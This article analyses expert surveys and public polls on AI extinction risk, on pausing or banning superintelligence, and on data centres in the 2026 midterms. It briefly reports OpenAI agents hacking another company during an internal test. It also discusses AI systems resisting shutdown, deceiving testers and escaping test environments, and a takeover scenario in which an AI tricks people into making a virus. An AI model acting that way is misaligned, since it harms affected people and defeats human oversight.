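People often misquote these figures as the chance of extinction alone, when they also include permanent disempowerment. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that superintelligence would be catastrophic, told the Washington state broadcaster TVW that the median researcher put the chance of AI killing everyone, if development continues, at roughly 10%. But a researcher who answered 10% might have put 2% on extinction and 8% on a future in which people survive but permanently lose power to machines.

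A forecasting tournament put the chance of AI causing human extinction this century at about 3%, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. That is lower than the AI Impacts results, but the tournament asked only about extinction, set a deadline and had different participants, which could explain some of the difference.

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 experts from 37 countries rated 24 kinds of risk over three rounds in late 2025, revising their answers after reading one another's reasoning. They judged 18 of the risks more than 10% likely to cause catastrophic harm by 2030. But losses of more than $100 billion counted as a catastrophe even if nobody died, and a single bad hurricane can cost that much, so we can infer very little about extinction from this result.

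### How far can the researcher surveys be trusted?

Only a small share of researchers answer AI Impacts' surveys. For the 2024 survey, it emailed 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 responses remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. The response rate in 2023 was 15%. When Grace (2024) summarised the 2023 results online in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a reader objected that researchers who weren't worried about AI might never have opened the survey.

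Worried researchers may have been more likely to reply, but only a very strong bias would mean that they are a tiny group. If researchers who put the risk at 10% or more were twice as likely to reply as the rest, they would make up 34% of all the researchers invited, instead of 51%. AI Impacts checked for response bias in 2023 and found that most groups had responded at similar rates. But it could compare only traits it knew about, and it didn't know how worried the nonrespondents were.

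Before a public discussion at Harvard University about AI's risk to human existence, the organisers asked the audience a question adapted from AI Impacts' 2023 survey of AI researchers. The mean answer was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' mean, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The question had changed slightly and more than two years had passed, but the paper also attributes the difference to the kind of people who attend such an event.

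Publishing a paper on machine learning doesn't make someone an expert on extinction. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had limited exposure to the core ideas of AI safety research. Learning those ideas might make them worry more, but people who already worry are also more likely to study them, so a link between knowledge and worry wouldn't show which came first.

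### Are experts calmer than the public?

Experts worry less than the public about AI's effect on jobs and its overall effect. The table compares the two groups' answers to four questions. The figures on jobs and overall effect come from Pew Research Center, which surveyed American experts and the general adult public in the second half of 2024. The others come from the Forecasting Research Institute.

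| Question | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years | 39% | 64% |
| Share of American work hours that generative AI will assist by 2030 | 18% | 10% |
| When AI will do 80% of eight-hour software tasks | 2030 | 2037 |

Experts expected AI to spread through workplaces faster than the public did, but a smaller share of them expected it to reduce the number of jobs. They may see AI as a tool that helps people work, and they may also be judging from their own careers, which have benefited from AI. However, around 70% of AI Impacts' 2024 respondents considered growing inequality a substantial or extreme concern.

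Researchers who are optimistic about AI's overall effect often still fear disaster. In its summary of the 2023 survey, AI Impacts reports that 68% of researchers thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones. Nearly half of them still gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. In the Cybernews survey, 48.5% of researchers expected AI to be good for humanity in the long term and 29.1% expected it to be bad, while 63.7% found it at least somewhat plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years.

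Views on extinction are harder to compare because researchers usually give probabilities, while the public reports how worried it is or picks a phrase such as "moderate risk". Politico's poll of six countries in mid-September 2026 found that between 55% and 65% of people, depending on the country, saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, according to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*. The share of researchers who saw such a risk is slightly lower, at 51%, if "moderate" means a probability of 10% or more, but only 26% if it means 25% or more. Politico didn't attach numbers to its answers, so it's impossible to say which comparison is right.

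Americans seem more likely than AI researchers to be nearly sure that AI will cause human extinction, although Politico polled the public almost two years after AI Impacts surveyed researchers, and after a summer of alarming news. In Politico's poll, 17% of Americans said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, compared with an average of 12% across the six countries. AI Impacts' published figures imply that at most about 14% of researchers gave a probability of at least 90%. A larger share would have raised the mean above 18.2%, even if everyone else had given the lowest answer consistent with the other figures. The true share is probably well below 14%.

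Like the public, researchers worry more about human misuse than about AI acting on its own. In 2024, 83% of them were substantially or extremely concerned that AI would help spread false information, compared with 77% for large-scale manipulation of public opinion and 46% for a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. In another study, only 3% of more than 4,000 AI researchers named a threat to humanity's existence when asked an open question about their main concern. However, someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10% could still name deepfakes as their main concern because they already exist.

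AI researchers and the public differed on how fast AI should develop, at least until recently. In 2024, AI Impacts asked researchers what global pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic about the future. Of those surveyed, 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. In each country in Politico's poll, between 45.1% and 50.8% of people thought AI had come far enough and should pause. A Russian news report had described these figures as the shares who saw risks in uncontrolled development.

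Researchers may have moved closer to the public since then. Nearly 40% of respondents to the Cybernews survey thought companies should slow development of the most advanced AI. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half favoured slowing or stopping it, apparently in the same survey. The sample of 103 is too small and too different from AI Impacts' to establish a trend.

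### What company staff believe

Researcher surveys probably include too few people from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. These companies publish less and less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its sample. That could affect the results, because *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) found that academics were more sceptical than company researchers that having AI take over the work of improving AI would lead to explosive growth in its abilities. Despite this divide, 20 of the 25 leading researchers interviewed for the study in August and September 2025 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks.

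Most other evidence about company staff comes from people who chose to speak out. In July 2026, more than 1,250 AI researchers signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, among them Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. Information Age's *‘Superhuman’ AI agents are actively stealing your data* says that they "begged" the American government to slow AI down, but the passages it quotes are milder. According to these passages, society "may need the option to buy time" and currently lacks the tools to control the pace of development. Someone who wanted development to continue at full speed for now, with a way to slow it in an emergency, could have signed.

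The number of signatures also can't show what share of staff agree with the letter, because those who didn't sign include both people who thought it misguided and any who agreed but worried about their jobs.

Jacob Coxon made the stronger claim, when he resigned from Anthropic that September, that AI's builders "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is over (Los Angeles Times, *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, 2026). Several current and former company researchers backed him. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, said that many researchers believed they were building something that could kill everyone (Common Dreams, *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*). Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic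 researcher’s human extinction warning*, 2026).

These statements are good evidence that such fears exist inside the companies, but they don't show how common the fears are. "Could kill us all" is also vague, since it could mean a 1% chance or a 50% chance.

Some company researchers have given numerical estimates, often based on different conditions. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the risk at more than 10% within ten years, but said the risk from present models was low. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) collects other estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about 50%, with no deadline. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, but only if there were no regulation or coordinated slowdown. If he expects governments to act, his estimate of what will actually happen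 could be much lower.

Irving's estimate comes from video interviews by Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour and broadly agrees with Coxon. It has published twelve of the 22 interviews it recorded with current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade says the group isn't representative. It found people through its own contacts, most of those who agreed to talk had something to say, and members of safety teams were overrepresented.

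Safety teams attract people who think AI is dangerous, and those who stay tend to believe that their work helps. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that absurdly high, said he would leave if he didn't think his work directly reduced the risk. Mary Phuong, also of Google DeepMind, urged viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her. Her point applies equally to staff who say that everything is fine.

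An anonymous survey of a random sample of staff would be much better evidence than any of this. Until someone conducts one, nobody can say whether the typical frontier developer employee's views are closer to Hubinger's or to those of the colleagues who have said nothing.

### Experts who doubt that superintelligence is coming

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has long argued that language models, the technology behind chatbots, won't reach human-level intelligence because they learn mostly from text and don't understand the physical world well enough. But he thinks human-level AI is possible and is working on other ways to build it.

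Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for years that language models cope badly with situations unlike those in their training data, and that making them larger won't fix this. He also signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, so his doubts about the technology haven't stopped him from worrying about it.

Many researchers share some of this doubt. In the Cybernews survey, 52.4% thought AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough, and only 19.4% thought current methods were enough. But two-thirds of the same researchers thought AGI already existed or would within five years, so at least 18% must have held this view while also thinking AGI required a breakthrough.

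One reply is that AI could find the missing breakthroughs itself. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that the best systems can now complete AI research tasks that take experts hours or days, up from tasks that took experts seconds in 2023. It argues that AI research may be automated before most other work because it is mostly digital and success is easy to measure. It therefore describes full automation within a few years as a serious possibility.

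The paper also reports weaknesses that Marcus would recognise. GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete, and a high benchmark score doesn't always mean that a model speeds up real work. The main disagreement is whether further progress will remove such weaknesses, as it did many earlier ones, or whether they reflect something that current methods can't learn. Results from today's systems can't settle this, but a sceptic could make their view testable by naming a specific task in advance.

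Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, doubt that AI will transform society quickly or that people will lose control of it. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they predict that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new technology slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They also think people can keep control with fairly ordinary measures, such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system may do.

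The weak point in the argument about slow adoption is that AI companies don't have to wait for others to adopt their products. They already delegate core research tasks to their own systems, so AI could become much more capable while hospitals and banks are still deciding whether to buy an older version. The July 2026 hack by OpenAI's agents also happened during an internal test, with no customers involved. Someone who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that this was an ordinary security failure that better security would fix. That is plausible for present systems, but the two sides disagree about whether it would be true of a superintelligence.

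### Experts who doubt that it would be dangerous

According to TVW, LeCun has also argued that people overstate the risk of an unstoppable AI takeover, and that the biggest danger is a few organisations controlling the AI through which everyone gets information. Scher replies that nobody knows how to build superintelligence safely, and that building it with current methods would go catastrophically wrong. They could both be right if LeCun means the systems he expects people to build and Scher means a superintelligence built with today's methods.

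Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects to how people argue that AI could cause human extinction. She says scientific claims must be falsifiable, meaning that evidence could in principle prove them wrong, and that claims that aren't falsifiable resemble religious arguments. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* compares predictions of extinction with Elon Musk's promises to put people on Mars. Anyone can check whether Musk has a working vehicle and a lander, but predictions of extinction include few details that can be checked this way.

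Khlaaf has a good point about the numbers. Nobody can test Hubinger's 10% the way one can test a weather forecast, by checking whether it rains on a tenth of the days given a 10% chance of rain. The claims behind his number are easier to test. Researchers can check whether AI systems resist shutdown, deceive their testers or break out of closed environments, and whether they do so more often as they become more capable. If more capable systems did so less often, the case for alarm would be weaker.

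Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University who has a doctorate in microbiology, challenges a scenario in which AI kills everyone with an engineered virus. He says that designing a virus isn't enough, because making it depends on getting the ingredients, temperature and order of steps exactly right. He argues that if this were easy, designing drugs would be easy too.

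Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts about advanced AI, replies that a much smarter system could trick a person into doing the laboratory work. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks an AI might use an automated laboratory instead. Both replies are about access to a laboratory, but Xing's main objection is that the biology would probably fail even with access.

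That objection is persuasive about today's AI systems, which don't far surpass the best virologists. It is weaker against a superintelligence, which would by definition be far better than those virologists and might need fewer failed attempts. But a superintelligence would still have to wait for cells to grow and experiments to finish, and people might notice what it was doing in the meantime.

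## What do people want governments to do about superintelligence?

Most Americans want AI development to slow down and the government to set safety rules for it. Majorities also oppose building superintelligence, at least until someone can show that it is safe. Support for an outright ban ranges from about a fifth of voters to more than two-thirds, depending largely on which other options the poll offers.

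### Stopping, slowing down or carrying on

The Quinnipiac University Poll gave adults four options for what American AI companies should do. In the results, released on 30 September 2026, 47% wanted the companies to slow down, and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. According to an Egyptian news report, El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, 14% favoured the current pace and 5% wanted companies to speed up.

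Two weeks earlier, CBS News had found that very few Americans wanted to stop AI completely. That is compatible with the 30% in Quinnipiac's poll, because the option they chose applied only to powerful systems, and only until someone had checked them.

In Politico's mid-September poll, 48% wanted to pause AI development, 31% wanted it to continue and 22% didn't know, according to The Blaze. The poll didn't offer slowing down as an option, which may be why pausing did so much better than stopping did in Quinnipiac's poll. A Reuters/Ipsos poll that autumn found that 55% of Americans considered a slowdown good and 13% considered it bad.

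When pollsters ask about superintelligence itself, most people oppose building it. Mousicos reports that in Bryson Gillette's poll of 1,000 registered voters in late September 2026, 58% opposed companies building it and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it. In Bryson Gillette's 2025 survey, 64% of adults didn't want superhuman AI on current terms, including 30% who thought nobody should ever develop it and 34% who would accept it once it was proven safe and controllable. For expert-level AI, according to the Future of Life Institute, 17% said nobody should ever develop it and 40% wanted to wait for proof.

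The Sanders–Casar bill would pause advanced AI until a new cabinet-level agency had set safety rules, but would ban superintelligence permanently, Forkast reports. In a Data for Progress poll of more than 1,300 likely voters, 68% supported the proposal and 25% opposed it, according to Common Dreams. The results were published only a day after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, so his warning can't explain much of that support.

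But the question combined the pause and the ban, so voters who supported the pause but opposed the ban had to accept or reject both. The 2025 survey suggests that there are many such voters. The bill also defines superintelligence broadly enough to include systems that only match human thinking across many fields, and violators could spend up to 20 years in prison. Some of the 68% might object to either provision.

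### Why a ban can win one choice and lose the next

The AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey of likely voters shows how much support for a ban depends on the alternative. The institute described three policies and made voters choose between two at a time:

- **Mandatory standards** would require companies to build safeguards into their most advanced models, including measures to prevent AI from helping to make bioweapons or evading human control.
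- **A ban** would block systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe.
- **No regulation** would leave users responsible for anything illegal they did with AI.

| Choice | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Mandatory standards or a ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |

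A voter who likes standards best, a ban second and no regulation least would choose standards in the first two rows and the ban in the third. This ranking is common. When the alternative was no regulation, 63% of voters chose the ban, but when it was standards, only 21% chose the ban and 13% were unsure. So at least 29% of voters (63 minus 21 minus 13) must have chosen the ban over no regulation and standards over the ban.

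The AI Policy Institute found the same pattern for data centres. Respondents preferred a ban on local data centres to allowing them without AI-specific rules, by 57% to 21%. When the alternative included safety rules and worker protections, support for the same ban fell to 38%, and 47% chose the regulated data centre.

People asked about a single proposal have to imagine what would happen without it. In autumn 2026 the United States still had no federal law regulating AI companies, so many voters who heard about the Sanders–Casar bill probably assumed the alternative was no rules at all. Some of the 68% who supported it would presumably have preferred strict standards. Their support is still meaningful, because the 63% to 17% result will be the relevant one if Congress ever has to choose between a ban and doing nothing.

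The institute's questions test support for banning superintelligence less directly. The ban they described covered every system more powerful than today's, including many that would be far from superintelligent, so someone who wanted better medical software could reject it and still want to ban superintelligence. The questions also described standards as stopping AI from evading human control. Anyone who believed that had little reason to choose a ban, though nobody has shown that standards could keep a superintelligence under human control.

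In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they could demonstrate control over it. At least 48% of voters must have both agreed with this and preferred standards to a ban. These views are compatible because a requirement to prove control is itself a safety standard, and it lets companies keep improving models that are not smarter than humans. People who want a ban can also agree with the requirement. Acquiescence bias, the tendency to agree with survey statements, may have inflated the 82% somewhat.

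Such a requirement would keep companies from building superintelligence until they could prove they could control it. Many voters who reject a "ban" therefore seem to accept a rule that, for now, would have the same effect on superintelligence.

### Does support survive the costs?

American politicians' most common objection to slowing down AI development is competition with China. Quinnipiac found that 81% of adults put safety ahead of staying in the lead on innovation, while 69% said it was important to keep competing with China, El Balad reports. At least half of adults must have given both answers. CBS also found that most Americans wanted the country to develop AI faster than China, even though they wanted development to slow down. Some may think that America is far enough ahead to slow down and keep its lead, or that China would slow down too. Others may not have considered the two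 questions together.

When people must choose between caution and speed, they usually choose caution. Balara (2025), in *Fox News Poll*, reports that eight in ten registered voters wanted careful development to manage the risks, while two in ten wanted rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?* reports that in September 2023 the AI Policy Institute asked voters about the "better us than China" argument in five different questions, and a majority rejected it each time.

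In a June 2024 AI Policy Institute poll, three-quarters of both Democrats and Republicans preferred a careful approach over moving as fast as possible to be first, according to TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition*. But the question described the careful approach as keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries. Voters could choose it for national security reasons, so the poll was a weak test of what they would sacrifice for safety.

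A better question in the same poll was what America should do with its lead. Half of voters wanted to use it to stop any country from building a powerful AI system, by enforcing safety restrictions and testing. Only 23% wanted to build powerful AI as fast as possible to gain a decisive advantage over China. The question still assumes America is ahead. A voter who chose restrictions might answer differently if China released a much better model.

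Medicine seems to be a stronger reason to continue. In the 2025 survey, 83% of adults told Bryson Gillette that curing diseases was a good reason to develop expert-level AI. But 57% did not want expert-level AI on current terms, so at least 40% agreed with the medical reason and still wanted to wait or never build it.

The promise of cures was less persuasive for superhuman AI. Only 58% called "ending disease, aging, and death" a good reason to build it. Perhaps people thought less powerful AI could find most of the cures, so they would seem to lose little by giving up superintelligence. Or perhaps some didn't want an end to ageing and death. It is also easier to rate a benefit than to give it up, so someone with a sick child might support a pause in general but oppose one that delayed a particular treatment.

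People also value economic growth. In the 2025 survey, 70% considered faster growth a good reason to develop expert-level AI. In the AP-NORC poll published on 8 October 2026, most adults thought it highly important for the government to grow the economy when dealing with AI. According to the Los Angeles Times, a larger share, about eight in ten, said the same about keeping AI under human control, and slightly under half said it about competing with China. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that protecting American workers ranked about as high as human control, so part of the public's caution is also economic.

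Several polls suggest that people would accept slower progress. Quinnipiac found 86% in favour of independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development" and 9% against. In the 2025 Axios Harris poll, 77% wanted companies to get AI right even if that meant slower progress, and 23% preferred speed despite possible errors, according to The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025).

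But slower AI development isn't a sacrifice for someone who already wants it. In Quinnipiac's poll, 77% of adults wanted companies to slow down or stop, so at least 63% both wanted this and supported the standards. To find out what people would give up, a pollster would have to name a loss they care about, such as smaller pay rises or a cancer drug arriving five years later.

### Who should make the rules?

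Americans prefer binding rules to voluntary promises. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, voters chose required government review of the most capable models over voluntary review by 65% to 22%, and government-led safety standards over company-led ones by 62% to 24%. The voluntary agreement that Donald Trump reached with technology executives in September 2026 included independent evaluations of models but no binding federal rules.

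Many people want companies to help set the rules too. In 2025, Gallup found that 54% wanted the government to create rules for AI companies and 53% wanted companies to create a shared set, so some respondents chose both. Only 16% thought each company should be able to write its own.

People can want the government to act and still doubt that it will act well. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports a 2026 poll in which 63% of voters lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. This doubt may help explain why international scientific organisations came first when Bryson Gillette asked who should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI. National regulators came a very close second, and technology companies came fourth.

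The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) found in February and March that 52% of Americans preferred the federal government to lead on AI and 15% preferred state governments, while a third were not sure. But few want to stop states from acting in the meantime. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 16% would bar states from regulating AI, half would let them do so until Congress passed a law, and 20% would let them set their own rules indefinitely.

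### Do campaigners' polls find more support?

Campaigning organisations such as the Future of Life Institute have a stake in many of these results. AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* (2026) says the institute aims to educate policymakers and the public about the "urgent need" for AI oversight, because of the catastrophic risks of superintelligence. The institute also has a sister organisation that lobbies for policies. If sponsorship strongly affected the answers, polls for these groups should consistently find more support than other polls do.

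The table compares them with polls by news organisations, universities and survey firms on roughly similar questions. It includes an early AI Policy Institute poll reported in Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*, an Economist/YouGov poll (YouGov, 2026), a question about a pause in Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025), and the summer results in Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026).

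| Subject | Polls for campaigning groups | Other polls |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 72% slow down, 8% speed up (Vox, 2023) | 65% too quick, 1% too slow (YouGov, May to June 2026); 64% too fast, 8% too slow (Los Angeles Times, October 2026) |
| Pause | 64% for an immediate pause until AI is proven safe (Future of Life Institute, 2025) | 67% for and 16% against a temporary pause (Verasight, 2025); 48% pause, 31% continue (The Blaze, September 2026) |
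| Safety checks | 71% for and 13% against mandatory tests before release (AI Policy Institute, June 2026) | 72% for tests by independent experts (Gallup, 2025); 86% for and 9% against independent standards (Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026) |
| Regulation | 73% for and 12% against strong regulation (Future of Life Institute, 2025) | 68% say the government has done too little, 8% too much (Annenberg Public Policy Center, June to July 2026) |

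The campaigners' figures are slightly higher on speed and regulation, but lower than Quinnipiac's on safety checks. Support for a pause differs more between Verasight and Politico than between Verasight and the Future of Life Institute. Verasight told people that "some experts" had proposed a pause on AI that could outperform humans at most tasks until stronger regulations were in place. Politico asked people to choose between pausing and continuing. Verasight probably raised support by mentioning experts and giving no opposing argument.

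A sponsor may have more influence over which results reach the headlines. The Future of Life Institute highlights the 64% who did not want superhuman AI on current terms, which sounds stronger than the 30% who wanted it never to be built. The AI Policy Institute's forced-choice questions also suit its position. In 2024, its director, Daniel Colson, said that voters thought stopping AI was unrealistic and giving companies free rein was risky, and that they wanted a "third way" with guardrails. The 2026 survey described those guardrails attractively and found that voters preferred them to a ban. The result is still informative, but a group that favoured a ban would probably have described the options differently.

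News reports can blur the wording further. In September 2023, an AI Policy Institute poll of 1,118 voters found that 63% thought regulation should actively prevent superintelligence, while 16% disagreed and 21% didn't know. PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI* also says the question was about "delaying" superintelligence, but someone who wants to delay it by ten years may not want to prevent it permanently.

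### Are people making up their answers?

Sceptics can argue that these polls measure opinions people make up on the spot. Bryson Gillette describes Americans' knowledge of AI as "broad, but not deep", and few people follow the debate over superintelligence closely. Respondents may base their answers on whatever the question mentions, which would help explain why support for a ban varies so much with the alternatives offered. Jain found that most people who think AI could end humanity don't rank it among their top issues.

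Some respondents also seem to support incompatible policies. In a Bryson Gillette poll, 52% of people working in AI or machine learning supported unrestricted development of advanced AI. The most popular approach in the same group was slow and heavily regulated development, so at least a few must have supported both. Nearly unanimous results are also suspicious. Gallup found that 97% of Americans think AI safety should be subject to rules, but that statement may be too hard to disagree with.

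The best evidence that polls on AI policy reflect real opinions is that their results are consistent. In six polls between 2023 and 2026 that asked in different ways whether AI should move faster, no more than 8% of people said it should. If people had chosen at random among Quinnipiac's four options, about a quarter would have told companies to speed up, but only 5% did. Support for speed rose to about a fifth when Fox and Axios Harris left out the middle options. The AI Policy Institute asked about federal oversight in eight different ways, and support ranged from 59% to 78%. The subject also isn't entirely new to people, since about half of the adults in Bryson Gillette's 2025 survey had thought about AI's long-term effects fairly often.

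People can consistently favor caution in polls without having thought about superintelligence in particular. Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. People who distrust these companies will tend to choose the more cautious answer to almost any question about them, even one they have never considered. The polls are therefore a fairly good guide to how Americans would react to a proposal to speed up AI, but a much poorer guide to whether they would choose a ban, a pause or strict standards after a real debate.

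## Does concern about AI decide how people vote?

Very few Americans chose a candidate mainly because of AI in the midterm elections of 3 November 2026. But more than half called AI data centres at least a major factor in their vote, and about three-quarters opposed having one built in their community. The exit poll questions were about data centres and AI's effect on society, so the answers show little about whether fear of superintelligence changed any votes.

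### Why a widespread fear may not affect elections

Salience is how important people think an issue is compared with others. A voter has only one vote for each office but dozens of issues to weigh. Suppose she wants a ban on superintelligence but cares more about her rent. If the candidate she prefers on housing opposes the ban, she will probably vote for him anyway. Her opinion on the ban also can't affect her choice if both candidates share it or if she doesn't know where they stand.

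The Argument's early-summer poll found an extreme gap between fear of AI and its priority as an issue. In the poll, 27% of registered voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% listed AI as one of their top two issues, Jain reports. 25% of voters thought extinction was likely but didn't list AI, so only about 2% thought it was likely and listed AI.

Even the few voters who prioritised AI weren't clearly more afraid of extinction than everyone else. About a third of them thought it likely, compared with 27% of other voters, but there were only about 180 of them and the published figures are rounded, so there may be no real difference. Those who didn't think extinction was likely must have put AI near the top of their list for other reasons, such as jobs, or because they thought even a small chance of extinction was serious enough.

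The poll's headline, that a quarter of voters think AI could end humanity "and don't care", is too strong. Someone who ranks AI third, after the cost of living and health care, might care about it a great deal.

Jain argues that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see AI affecting their own lives, and that opinion can then move quickly. He compares this to opinion on abortion. Polls had shown that overturning *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights nationally, would be unpopular, but not how much it would hurt Republicans once it happened in 2022. His poll also found that voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the industries already most exposed to AI, which fits this argument.

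### Did AI become a higher priority during 2026?

Few voters put AI first that autumn, even after OpenAI's agents had hacked another company and Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic with a warning about extinction. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank wary of AI regulation, cites an October poll by the New York Times and Siena in which less than 1% called AI and data centres the most important issue in their vote for Congress. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) gives a figure of 3% from an NBC News poll the same month. In *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, Mills (2026) reports that AI came last, at 1%, when the Republican polling firm Cygnal asked after the election what had driven people's votes.

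The exit polls seem to show something quite different. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* reports that 23% of voters told NBC News that data centres were "crucial" to their vote for Congress, and another 33% called them a "major" factor.

| Poll | Date in 2026 | Question, in brief | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Argument, in Jain | 29 May to 3 June | AI is one of the top two issues | 6% |
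| New York Times/Siena, in Cato Institute | October | AI and data centres are the most important issue in the vote for Congress | Under 1% |
| NBC News, in Reason | October | AI data centres are the most important issue facing the country | 3% |
| NBC News exit poll, in Nazzaro and Frazin | November | How much data centres mattered to the vote for Congress | 23% crucial, 33% major |
| Cygnal, in Mills | After the election | What drove people's votes | 1% |

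The polls in this table counted answers differently, so their figures don't show a rise from 6% to 23% followed by a collapse. The Argument let people choose two issues, the October polls counted only one, and the exit poll let people call any number of issues crucial. According to the article in Reason, 3% is still much higher than in 2024, when nobody would have named data centres. That is plausible, but the article gives no 2024 figure.

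Opposition to data centres probably grew. Fortune (2025) reported a September 2025 poll in which 44% of Americans would have welcomed one nearby. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes an August 2026 survey in which 65% of adults opposed building one in their community. In the November exit poll, 76% were opposed. The size of the increase is uncertain because the 2025 question was worded differently and the exit poll covered only voters.

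### What did "crucial" mean in the exit polls?

Exit pollsters interview people who have just voted, and now also many who vote early. Their large samples are useful for comparing groups of voters, but a voter who calls an issue crucial hasn't necessarily changed her vote because of it.

Many voters call more than one issue crucial. CNN's analysis of its own voter poll, carried by Scripps News as *Inside the coalition that powered Democrats’ midterm victory*, found that 62% of people who voted for a Democratic House candidate called government corruption crucial and 59% said the same of the cost of living. At least 21% therefore chose both. Fewer than three in ten called AI data centres crucial. When CNN asked for the nation's single top issue, AI wasn't among the six options, so that question can't show how many would have put AI first.

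Nazzaro and Frazin report that the economy and high fuel prices ranked above data centres as concerns among all voters. Many of the 56% who called data centres a crucial or major concern probably cared about prices too, and their answers don't show which mattered more to them.

Sunnucks reports in *Blue blowout* that Democrats made up 65% of those who called AI and data centres crucial or major, and 64% of those who opposed a local data centre. "Democrats" here almost certainly means people who voted for Democratic candidates. Opponents were 76% of the electorate, so the Democrats among them were about 49% of all voters. That is far too many to be people who identify as Democrats, since CNN found that only about six in ten Democratic House voters did.

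We can use these figures to estimate roughly how the parties differed. CNN found that 88% of Democratic House voters opposed a local data centre. If those opponents were 49% of the electorate, all Democratic House voters were about 55% of it. On that assumption, about two-thirds of Democratic House voters called AI and data centres crucial or major, compared with about 44% of everyone else.

The split was probably similar among those who called the issue crucial. If "fewer than three in ten" means 27% to 29%, Democratic voters made up 65% to 69% of that group. They were overrepresented, but at least three in ten people in the group did not vote Democratic.

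The party gap doesn't show that opposing data centres won votes for Democrats. President Trump promoted data centres and many Democrats campaigned against them, so someone who already planned to vote Democratic could have adopted the party's position and then called the issue crucial. The figures would look the same if people had opposed data centres first and moved towards the Democrats as a result.

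The August survey of 1,000 adults offers slightly better evidence. Of those who opposed a local data centre, 48% intended to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25% for the Republican. The researchers still found a link between opposition and voting intention after accounting for party, ideology and demographic traits, but the controls they mention don't include approval of Trump. Republicans who had become unhappy with Trump over tariffs or the war with Iran might have turned against both their party's candidates and the data centres he praised.

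Many voters opposed data centres but didn't let that decide their vote. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most self-identified Republicans didn't want a data centre in their area but still voted mainly for Republicans.

### Data centres on local ballots

Voters could act on the issue much more easily when it had its own ballot measure. Someone voting for governor can also vote against a data centre without giving up any other priority, so even an issue she ranks tenth can produce a decisive result.

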